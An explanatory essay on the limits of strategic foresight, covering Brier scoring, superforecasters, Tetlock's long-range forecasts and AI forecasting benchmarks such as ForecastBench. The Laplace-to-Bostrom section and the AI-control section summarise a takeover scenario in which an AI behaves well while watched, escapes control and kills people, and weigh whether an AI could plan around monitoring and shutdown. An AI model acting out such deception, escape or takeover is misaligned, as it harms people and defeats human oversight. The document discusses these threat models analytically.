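# The limits of strategic foresight: could a planner anticipate the future far better than humans do?

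## What would it mean to foresee the future far better than people do?

Strategic foresight is the ability to judge uncertain, high-stakes outcomes in advance well enough to choose better actions. Generals, investors and governments depend on it, and their judgments are often wrong. In the debate about artificial intelligence, people disagree about how much better anyone could do. Some writers on catastrophic risk assume that a superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, could foresee events and plan around people in ways no human strategist can match. Others think the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to improve foresight much.

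### Three abilities under one name

People use "foresight" for at least three abilities. Forecasting means stating the probability that a defined event will happen by a given date. Predicting the effect of an action means working out what would happen if someone took it, even if nobody has tried it before. Planning means choosing actions to reach a goal, often with later actions depending on what happens along the way.

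Suppose a coffee chain is considering opening a shop in a small town. Its analyst may accurately forecast that coffee sales in the town will grow next year and that the one existing café will still be open in December. The chain can't learn from either forecast what its own arrival would do. The café might cut its prices, close, or carry on as before. The analyst's data may even be misleading on this point. Because the chain picks busy towns, the towns that have its shops may well have high coffee sales. That pattern is useful for forecasting sales in those towns, but it isn't evidence that opening a shop raises sales.

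Now suppose the chain's manager correctly estimates a 60% chance that the café would hold its prices and a 40% chance that it would cut them. On an ordinary long lease, the shop would earn £80,000 if the café holds its prices and lose £150,000 if it cuts them. That is an average loss of £12,000 (0.6 × 80,000 − 0.4 × 150,000), so a manager who considers only the long lease stays out. Another manager with the same probabilities might think of asking for a lease with an early exit at a higher rent. If the shop would then earn £70,000 in the first case and lose £50,000 in the second, opening it earns £22,000 on average. The second manager plans better by finding a better option, with the same knowledge of the future.

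People can predict how others will fare and still misjudge their own prospects. In 1999 the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo ran an experiment in which participants chose whether to enter a market where profit depended on each entrant's rank. In some rounds chance set the ranks, and in others skill did. The Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials on business and innovation, reports that total profit averaged $16.87 a round when ranks were random and −$1.56 when they depended on skill, because too many people entered. In the skill rounds, participants expected the other entrants to lose money, which was about right, but wrongly expected to make money themselves. *Overconfidence*, a chapter of an online text on behavioural economics, gives Camerer and Lovallo's explanation that people who had volunteered for a contest of skill neglected the fact that their rivals had volunteered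 too. Moore and colleagues found in 2007, however, that too many people entered only when the industry looked easy to compete in.

People disagree about how closely these abilities go together. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would kill everyone, treat intelligence as prediction and steering in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement to the book. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critical review, objects that calling both "intelligence" assumes the conclusion. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute without clearing the traffic. According to the reviewer, steering also requires feedback, memory, persistent goals and some means of acting. This is a fair objection to the definition, but it doesn't show that the abilities will stay separate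 in practice, since engineers can add memory and means of acting to a system that already predicts well.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasting is the easiest of these abilities to measure, because one can wait and see. (Nobody gets to observe how the coffee chain would have done on the lease it turned down.) The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not:

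Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Here is how it works for four forecasts about the town.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The café is still open in December | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Coffee sales grow this year | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Another chain opens by June | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| The council raises parking charges | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.50, so the Brier score is 0.125. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The parking forecast accounts for nearly three quarters of the total, which is one reason four questions are far too few to judge anybody's skill. Brier's original formula gives scores twice as large for yes-or-no questions, and some publications still use it.

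The score rewards honesty. If an event has probability *p* given everything the forecaster knows, and the forecaster states *f*, the expected score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *f* = *p*. The remaining *p*(1 − *p*) is irreducible error, which even the best possible forecaster with the same information cannot avoid. For a fair coin it is 0.25.

A forecaster is well calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose it rains on 40 days out of 100. A forecaster who gives a 40% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. A second forecaster gives a 70% chance on 50 of the days, and it rains on 35 of them,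 then gives a 10% chance on the other 50, and it rains on 5. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.15 and is more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score is weak on rare events, and the events strategists most fear are often rare. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their squared gaps are 0.980 and 0.9998, almost the same, although the first forecaster thought the disaster a hundred times likelier. A logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, separates them, with penalties of 4.6 and 9.2. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers train AI systems to predict with logarithmic scores like this.

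Two human benchmarks come up throughout the debate. Superforecasters are people selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments where thousands of entrants answer the same questions. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 62 cents, the market's probability for the event is roughly 62%. A trader who thinks the chance is 75% can expect to make 13 cents by buying one, and such purchases push the price up.

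### From Laplace to Bostrom

The classic picture of perfect foresight comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *Essay on probabilities* (1814), he imagined an intelligence that knew, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and was vast enough to analyse all this data. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and the future would be as present as the past. Laplace had astronomy in mind. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as a single object and predicted its return for late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and the comet passed around the Sun within weeks of the date he predicted. Laplace held that a molecule of air moves just as regularly as a planet, and that only our ignorance makes it look otherwise, but he expected the human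 mind to remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he imagined.

Laplace's intelligence has complete data as well as unlimited reasoning, and being cleverer supplies only the reasoning. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, see Laplace's argument as one reason people assume that a clever enough agent could excel at anything. They reply that real observers only ever have approximate measurements, which are not good enough for long forecasts of chaotic systems because small errors about the present grow exponentially. Laplace's intelligence also never acts, and it has no goals or opponents.

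In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, gives them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) lists the skills in strategizing as planning, forecasting and the analysis that raises the chance of reaching a distant goal. According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide, strategizing would allow "achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition". This superpower is measured against the skill of rival strategists, so an AI could lose it if its opponents became equally good.

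Bostrom also sketched how an AI might take over. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself, until it does most of that work and becomes far more capable. It then prepares in secret by drawing up a robust long-term plan, behaving well while people are watching, and escaping their control if it needs to. Finally it acts in the open, perhaps killing people at the outset so they cannot resist. Most of the foresight is needed in the secret phase, because the plan has to work whatever people do once they notice.

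Superior strategy matters when somebody is trying to stop you. Bostrom argued that without opponents, a civilisation no more intelligent than ours could eventually take over much of the reachable universe, provided it was patient, careful about existential risks and internally coordinated. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the guide quotes, doubted that much more intelligence would bring much more power. He pointed out that brains had already grown a great deal before humans appeared, without any comparable gain in power.

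### Headroom

Headroom, the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance, varies from task to task. Heninger and Johnson describe two ways it can be small. A task can be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly. For example, anyone who knows tic-tac-toe can force a draw, even against a superintelligence. Or a task can be so hard that nobody could do it well, which they call a "low ceiling". Their example is forecasting the weather more than about ten days ahead, where simulations do worse than a guess based on the historical averages for the place.

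A computer first beat the human chess champion in 1997, when a handicap of one pawn was enough to put the human back ahead. Programs can now give away about 2.4 pawns, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. So the best human players were far from the limit of chess skill, and their results against each other could not have shown this.

The same difficulty arises with forecasts. A poor Brier score on football matches may mean that the forecasters are poor or that the matches are close to coin tosses. Sports leagues try to make matches even, with salary caps and rules that give weak teams first pick of new players. According to the post, prediction markets beat someone who always says 50% by only 0.04 Brier points in American football. On Metaculus, a forecasting site with many geopolitical questions, the professionals beat a simple baseline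 by 0.13. Some of that difference comes from the choice of questions, because forecasters score well on easy ones, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

The post also estimates how much better forecasting could get. On its scale, an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters about 35, the best team perhaps 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. Three analogies with past improvements, one of them the chess handicap, suggest that the best possible AI would score 56, 65 or 85. If the market put a 50% chance on an event that will in fact happen, those AIs would on average put it at 54%, 56% or 62%. These are guesses based on what the post calls napkin math, and converting a chess handicap in pawns into forecasting points is a stretch, but they give a sense of scale. An edge of a few percentage points is worth a lot to someone who makes thousands of bets,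 but much less to a planner whose whole plan depends on one event.

Headroom also depends on what the forecaster knows. The best possible election forecast from public polls is less accurate than the best possible forecast that also uses the parties' private polls, so a system could gain foresight by collecting more information without becoming more intelligent. A low limit on forecasting accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean a low limit on how good plans can be, as the coffee chain's two leases show.

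### Why it matters for the control of AI

A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book says the book leaves open whether an AI whose goals conflict with ours would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity. Solving technical problems would not be enough, because people and institutions would respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "strategic competence" for the ability to anticipate such responses, allocate resources, revise plans and adapt when a first attempt fails. It says that anyone who proposes a scenario of this kind should explain why the system would have that ability. Foresight also matters for manipulating individuals. Heninger and Johnson note that it is easier to control someone if you can predict how they will react to whatever you show them. Even if an AI system's foresight is tightly limited, it can still cause a disaster by mistake.

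The answer also affects where safety work should go. In a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a chain in which greater capability leads to greater power, and greater power to loss of control. If a very capable system could plan its way past every barrier people set up, there is little hope of keeping it from power, and safety depends on alignment, which means making sure the system does not act against human interests. If it could not, then monitoring, the ability to shut systems down, and limits on access can contribute much more to safety.

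People who expect vastly superior foresight see no reason why human ability should be near the limit. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project concedes that it is hard to say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but says Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. It expects AI systems to exceed people by so much that the finer comparisons stop mattering. Such a system would only need to plan better than the people opposing it, not to have Laplace's certainty. Narayanan and Kapoor think that chess is a misleading guide and that people already perform close to the limit in some important areas. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Like Barak and Edelman in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, they compare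 AI with people assisted by AI. Barak and Edelman expect the chaos of real life to bring diminishing returns to elaborate long-term strategy.

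## How far ahead can the best human forecasters see?

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and what would come next (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). They couldn't all be right, so he began to collect experts' forecasts and wait to see what happened. By 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living.

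In the forecasts Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), most of which reached one, three or five years ahead, experts had trouble beating well-informed people from other fields. On changes of leader, policy and the economy, they also had trouble beating a simple rule that assumes things will change as often as they have before. Everyone's accuracy fell as the forecasts reached further ahead, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the subject. People often sum up these results by saying that experts did no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, which is an exaggeration according to Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

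### The superforecasters

Tetlock's first project measured how well experts already forecast. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament between research teams to find out how much better forecasts could get. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. According to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026), the project had more than 9,000 participants and about 600 questions, with forecasts reaching from 1 to 549 days ahead. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information.

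In September 2011, for example, forecasters estimated how likely the European Union was to make Serbia an official candidate for membership by 31 December. It did so the following March, so the answer was no. Participants could change their forecasts at any time. The organisers randomly assigned some to a short course in probability, and some to teams that debated each other's forecasts. At the end of each year they named the top 2% "superforecasters" and let them work together the next year.

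*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) compares the groups 30 days before each question's answer was known. Untrained people working alone had a Brier score of 0.19, trained teams 0.14 and superforecasters 0.08, where lower is better. About a fifth of the events happened. Someone who knew this in advance and gave every event a 20% chance would have scored 0.16, which is better than the untrained individuals, slightly worse than the trained teams, and twice the superforecasters' score.

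Luck can't explain much of this, because the organisers picked superforecasters on one year's results and scored them on later questions. But the gap reflects both talent and the benefit of having excellent teammates. Among individuals, past accuracy best predicts future accuracy. Martin cites a review that found frequent updating to be a better predictor than intelligence, and intelligence a better predictor than tests of expert knowledge.

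Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote in their 2015 book *Superforecasting* that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary participants looking 100 days ahead. The superforecasters were looking three times as far ahead, but still less than a year.

The organisers also improved the crowd's combined forecast. In a talk for the Long Now Foundation, Tetlock described giving extra weight to the best forecasters and then pushing the combined forecast away from 50%. If everybody says about 66%, the real chance is probably higher, because each person is being a little cautious and may know only part of the evidence. With the formula and setting that Martin uses, 66% becomes 73%.

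### Five, ten and 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked small groups about the more distant future. In 1988 and again in 1997, he asked for the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by at least one test explosion. In 1997 he added 40 questions about secessions and border changes. The same people gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last forecast period ended in 2022. Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly, whereas people could not have usefully forecast who would be president of the United States in 25 years.

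The Brier scores show how accuracy fell as the forecasts extended further ahead. The "rule" assigns each case a probability equal to how often such changes actually happened over the period. Nobody could have known those frequencies in advance, so beating the rule takes some skill.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: rule | Nuclear: non-specialists | Nuclear: specialists | Borders: rule | Borders: non-specialists | Borders: specialists |
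|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Error grows partly because more of the events have happened by the later dates. Only 10% of the border changes had happened after five years, against 23% after 25, and it is easier to get a low error score when few events happen. Comparing the forecasters' error with the rule's is fairer. On borders, their error was about a third lower than the rule's at five and ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was still half the rule's at 25 years.

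Those specialists gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that did go nuclear within 25 years, and 9% to the rest. Other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. When the specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they weren't just raising more alarms. Border specialists had no such advantage over non-specialists. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this may be because people understand the engineering needed to build a bomb much better than the politics that moves a border.

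Tetlock and colleagues report that the specialists kept their edge on the nuclear questions even without easy cases such as Sweden and Brazil, which any newspaper reader could arguably have ruled out. This held whether the hard cases were only the countries that went nuclear or a longer list that included Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away from doing so. India and Pakistan tested bombs the next year, and North Korea did in 2006.

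Still, the study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent roughly a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate, but every nuclear success comes from India, Pakistan or North Korea. A forecaster with a sound view of those three countries would therefore score well repeatedly.

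Distant forecasts also require some arithmetic. If a risk stays constant and has a 10% chance of striking within five years, its chance within 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most people who started at 10% or more gave lower probabilities for later dates than this formula implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula.

Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the scores and extended them. On those curves, border forecasts stop beating a constant forecast of 50% shortly after the 50-year mark, while the nuclear specialists still beat it after a century. Beating it is very easy when events are rare. Someone who ruled out every border change would have scored 0.23 at 25 years, better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

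### Why long-range records are thin

To score a 25-year forecast, somebody has to write down a precise question, keep the answers and still care 25 years later. Most old forecasts didn't answer a precise question. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, takes examples from a 2018 collection of technology forecasts. One forecast, from 1977, was that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon. New cars sold in 2000 averaged about 28.5 in government tests, but all the cars on the road averaged about 22, so whether the forecast was right depends on which cars its author meant.

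Other forecasts held up well. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. But population changes slowly, and governments count it. Open Philanthropy points out that for many other quantities, the agency that measured them when the forecast was made may no longer do so reliably when it's time to check the answer. These old forecasts also didn't include probabilities, so we can't tell from them whether the forecasters were well calibrated.

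Good long-range forecasters are hard to identify because their forecasts take so long to check. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, calls even excellent forecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Superforecasters earned that title on questions that resolved within about 18 months. Someone who starts making 25-year forecasts at age 40 will be 65 before learning how accurate the first ones were.

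We may learn little about the biggest risks even from a well-kept record. In 1997 Tetlock asked forecasters for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation specialists said 11% within 25 years, and other forecasters said 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists got better scores. If someone had used one by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 over the 10- and 25-year forecasts against 0.73 for the others (lower is better). This single outcome fits a wide range of true risks. Even with a 5% risk every year, there would have been a 28% chance that nobody used one in 25 years. The two groups gave almost the same probabilities for 50 and 100 years, so knowing which group scored better doesn't help much with the period to 2097.

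### Bias, information and noise

Superforecasters have better Brier scores than other forecasters, but the scores don't show why. Satopää and colleagues' BIN model splits a forecaster's error into three parts, which they explain with two tosses of a fair coin. The forecaster has to give the probability that both land heads, which is 25% without further knowledge.

- **Information.** A forecaster who sees the first toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. The forecast moves around, but it moves with the truth.
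- **Bias.** A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, and will be too high on average in every round.
- **Noise.** A forecaster who sees an unrelated toss, and takes it for the first one, also says 50% or 0%. These forecasts are right on average, but their movements have nothing to do with the outcome.

For real events, the model uses a hidden scale. Everything that bears on an event adds up to a number Z\*, with a variance of 1, and the event happens if Z\* is above zero. The forecaster has an impression of that number, Z. The three parts are then:

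bias = mean of Z − mean of Z\*

information = covariance of Z and Z\*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

Information runs from 0, for someone who knows nothing relevant, to 1, for someone who knows everything. In the model, forecasters don't notice their own bias and noise, so they treat their impression, Z, as free of both and state the probability Φ(Z/√(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With enough forecasts on enough questions, researchers can estimate bias, information and noise.

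Compared with untrained individuals, superforecasters had far less noise (0.28 against 1.02), more information (0.60 against 0.32) and almost no bias. The effect of changing one of these factors depends on the other two, so Satopää and colleagues averaged over every order of changing them. By this measure, lower noise accounts for about half of the superforecasters' advantage, lower bias for about a third and better information for about a sixth. Two months before an answer was due, the superforecasters had only slightly more information than ordinary trained teams, and much of their lead came from lower noise and bias.

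The researchers had designed the probability course to reduce bias, so they were surprised that it worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Satopää and colleagues conclude that "discipline may matter more than creativity", whereas earlier accounts had praised superforecasters for spotting clues that others missed. Noise in this model is any variation that doesn't track the outcome, so it could include effects that the model leaves out. The researchers tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the right answer, and it recovered the three parts reasonably well.

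The result matters for machines because a forecaster can reduce noise without learning anything about the world. Removing all noise would cut an ordinary forecaster's Brier score by roughly half. The usual way to remove some of it is to average many forecasts of the same question. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a follow-up by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging also helps with distant forecasts, and in Tetlock's long-range study it brought the largest gains at 25 years.

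A computer program can make 50 fresh forecasts of one event and average them, which a person can't easily do because the first forecast affects the rest. This may be one advantage of the AI forecasters that de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, now considers close to the best humans. But averaging removes only noise, the errors that differ from one attempt to the next. If a program has a bias that makes it misread the evidence in the same way every time, its average will be just as wrong. A forecaster with no noise or bias left can improve only by getting more information.

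### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Recent progress in AI has been hard to forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

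| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd said 32%, more than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd said 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most people said 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
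| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters said $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters, both human and AI, put the chance of this happening that year at 5%. They were wrong about an event only a few months away, well within the range where superforecasters usually do best.

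Todd's account of his own errors suggests that the forecasters made avoidable mistakes rather than that these events were unpredictable. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

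Some people also got much closer using public information. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasts were too low on two other tests. On simple computer tasks the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%, and on a cybersecurity test the forecasts were 20 points too low. Since one group predicted the FrontierMath score to within a point, chance can't fully explain the error of others who expected a lower score a year later.

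Superforecasters' habits may have worked against them here. They had built their reputations on questions where, about four times out of five, things stayed as they were. Caution about change scores well on such questions but badly when a steep trend continues. Forecasters who expect rapid change can also be wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

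The forecasting failures Todd lists are correlated, because the benchmark scores, the revenue and the mathematics all depend heavily on how fast AI improves. A forecaster who misjudged that pace would miss on all of them. If progress had stalled in 2025, the same cautious forecasters would have looked right on nearly every question. Alexander writes that some experts don't think there is any special problem to explain. Most forecasters were also right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

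Astral Codex Ten suggests that some questions about AI may have almost no irreducible error. Whether advanced AI is within easy reach is a fact about the technology, so someone who understood it well enough could already know most of the answer. The social side of AI looks less predictable. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo published in 2021. The scenario correctly described text predictors becoming chatbots and then agents that act for their users, and came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. Its forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly failed.

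## Do AI systems now forecast better than the best people?

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions about public events in the next few weeks or months. They aren't far ahead in either of two continuing contests between people and machines. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models still couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought they were close. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but the results of both contests support his view.

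### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a scaffold, a program that organises the model's searches, repeated attempts and final answer. Suppose someone asks one whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026, a question that Metaculus put to bots that winter. A typical system would work roughly like this:

1. It breaks the question into smaller ones, such as whether OpenAI has hired banks, and how long other large companies took to file after doing so.
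2. It searches the news for each of these and drops pages that are out of date or irrelevant.
3. It makes several separate forecasts, often with different language models.
4. It combines them, either by taking the median or by having another model read all the reasoning and choose a number.
5. It corrects that number for mistakes the system tends to make.

The company Cassi AI built its system around the first four steps, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). Metaculus runs 65 simpler bots of its own, all with the same short prompt and a summary of the news. The prompt instructs the model to write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, one way the answer could turn out to be no, and one way it could turn out to be yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world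 changes slowly most of the time. The model then gives a probability.

Combining several forecasts reduces noise. Metaculus reports that the bot that won its contest in the second quarter of 2025 made five forecasts for each question. Some developers include a model because its errors differ from the others'.

The last step, recalibration, depends on the system's record. If events it gave a 90% chance have happened only 80% of the time, its developer can have the program replace 90% with 80%. Many developers also limit forecasts to a range, such as 3% to 97%. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, so a limit like this lowers the system's score only slightly when a confident forecast is right and avoids a large penalty when it is wrong.

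Most winning bots combine forecasts, recalibrate them and set limits, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, a summary of lessons for bot makers from its contests. Winners also used more research sources, about 1.7 on average against 1.0 for the rest. A good scaffold helped about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model, but it couldn't make up for a weak model.

Much of the AI systems' advantage comes from how much they can read. For one question, Preseen's system read through election results that Ethiopia's election board had published in Amharic. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He also notes that the systems can't open some web pages that people can, sometimes misapply probability, and can be too confident in their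 reasoning.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the only benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. It has dataset questions and market questions. A program writes the dataset questions from templates, using data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and often concern one-off events.

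In October 2025 superforecasters still had a clear lead over AI systems. Their difficulty-adjusted Brier score was 0.081, against 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (lower is better), according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a survey of 11 analyses. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between the best AI systems and the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked first among the AI systems, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

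The institute's p-value for Cassi was 0.41. If Cassi's system were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. For the xAI and DeepMind entries, the figure was around 15%. The institute says its results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

AI systems caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 entries were ahead of them by July on a preliminary leaderboard that counts only those questions. Dataset questions suit AI systems because answering them well means looking up a lot of data and working out how often similar things have happened. The institute therefore paid more attention to the market questions, where Cassi's system became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

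The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one round of questions. ForecastBench has not collected forecasts from them since. The AI systems have answered later questions, so on market questions the institute compares each group with the market instead of comparing the two directly. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data and code, reports that the superforecasters scored 0.083 on the 57 market questions from 2024 whose answers are known, beating the market price's 0.100 by 0.017. Cassi beat the market by 0.022 on the later questions it answered.

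This comparison is fair only if the market was as hard to beat in 2024 as it was later. If prediction markets have become more accurate since 2024, Cassi's result is more impressive than it looks. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters got an easier mix of questions and found that the mix made almost no difference. The institute warns that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

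The best-known reply to the institute is *Not So Fast* (2026), from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer. *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss a question and keep revising. The complaint is reasonable, since teams did better than individuals in the Good Judgment Project's experiments. But ForecastBench uses the median of 39 people's forecasts, which already removes much of the noise in any one person's judgment, though it can't supply the information people would have shared in discussion.

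Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions test what the institute says they do. The institute's examples include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can answer both largely from sports statistics and temperature records. Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations and risks with little data. In that work it hasn't found that language models match superforecasters, though it says the sample is small.

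The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 baseline. No results seem to have appeared by early December. Good Judgment argues that if the new round is like the last one, it will update the baseline without fixing the basic flaw. The company would prefer a contest in which forecasters keep revising their forecasts on questions that real decision-makers have asked.

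### The market price as an opponent

Each market question on ForecastBench comes with a market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so a system can do quite well by copying that price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, which is close to copying. The superforecasters had the prices too, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

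Dominus calculated how much copying helps. The table gives figures for market questions in August 2026, using the benchmark's own index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which a perfect forecaster scores 100.

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50.0 |
| The institute's own plain language models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price that came with the question | 70.9 |
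| Copies the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The plain models scored barely better than always answering 50% when they weren't given the market price. Seeing the price improved their scores a great deal, but they would have done better still by copying it exactly. These models lack the search tools of a full forecasting system, so we can conclude little about Cassi from their scores. But the result does show that a model can get a respectable score on market questions almost entirely from the market price.

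Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market, including the superforecasters' median. Of these, 442 were clearly worse than the market and none was clearly better, after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few entries out of hundreds will look good by luck. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Tested alone, each beat the market by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters). Dominus thinks testing them alone is fair because other people had already named them in public. That argument is weaker for Cassi, which people had named because it topped the same leaderboard.

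The test is also stricter than Dominus describes, because it compares forecasts with the price on the day they were due, not the price that entrants saw. The later price is ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 69 beat the older price, though Dominus didn't test how many of those were lucky. So the best systems may well improve slightly on the prices they start from, by about as much as superforecasters do.

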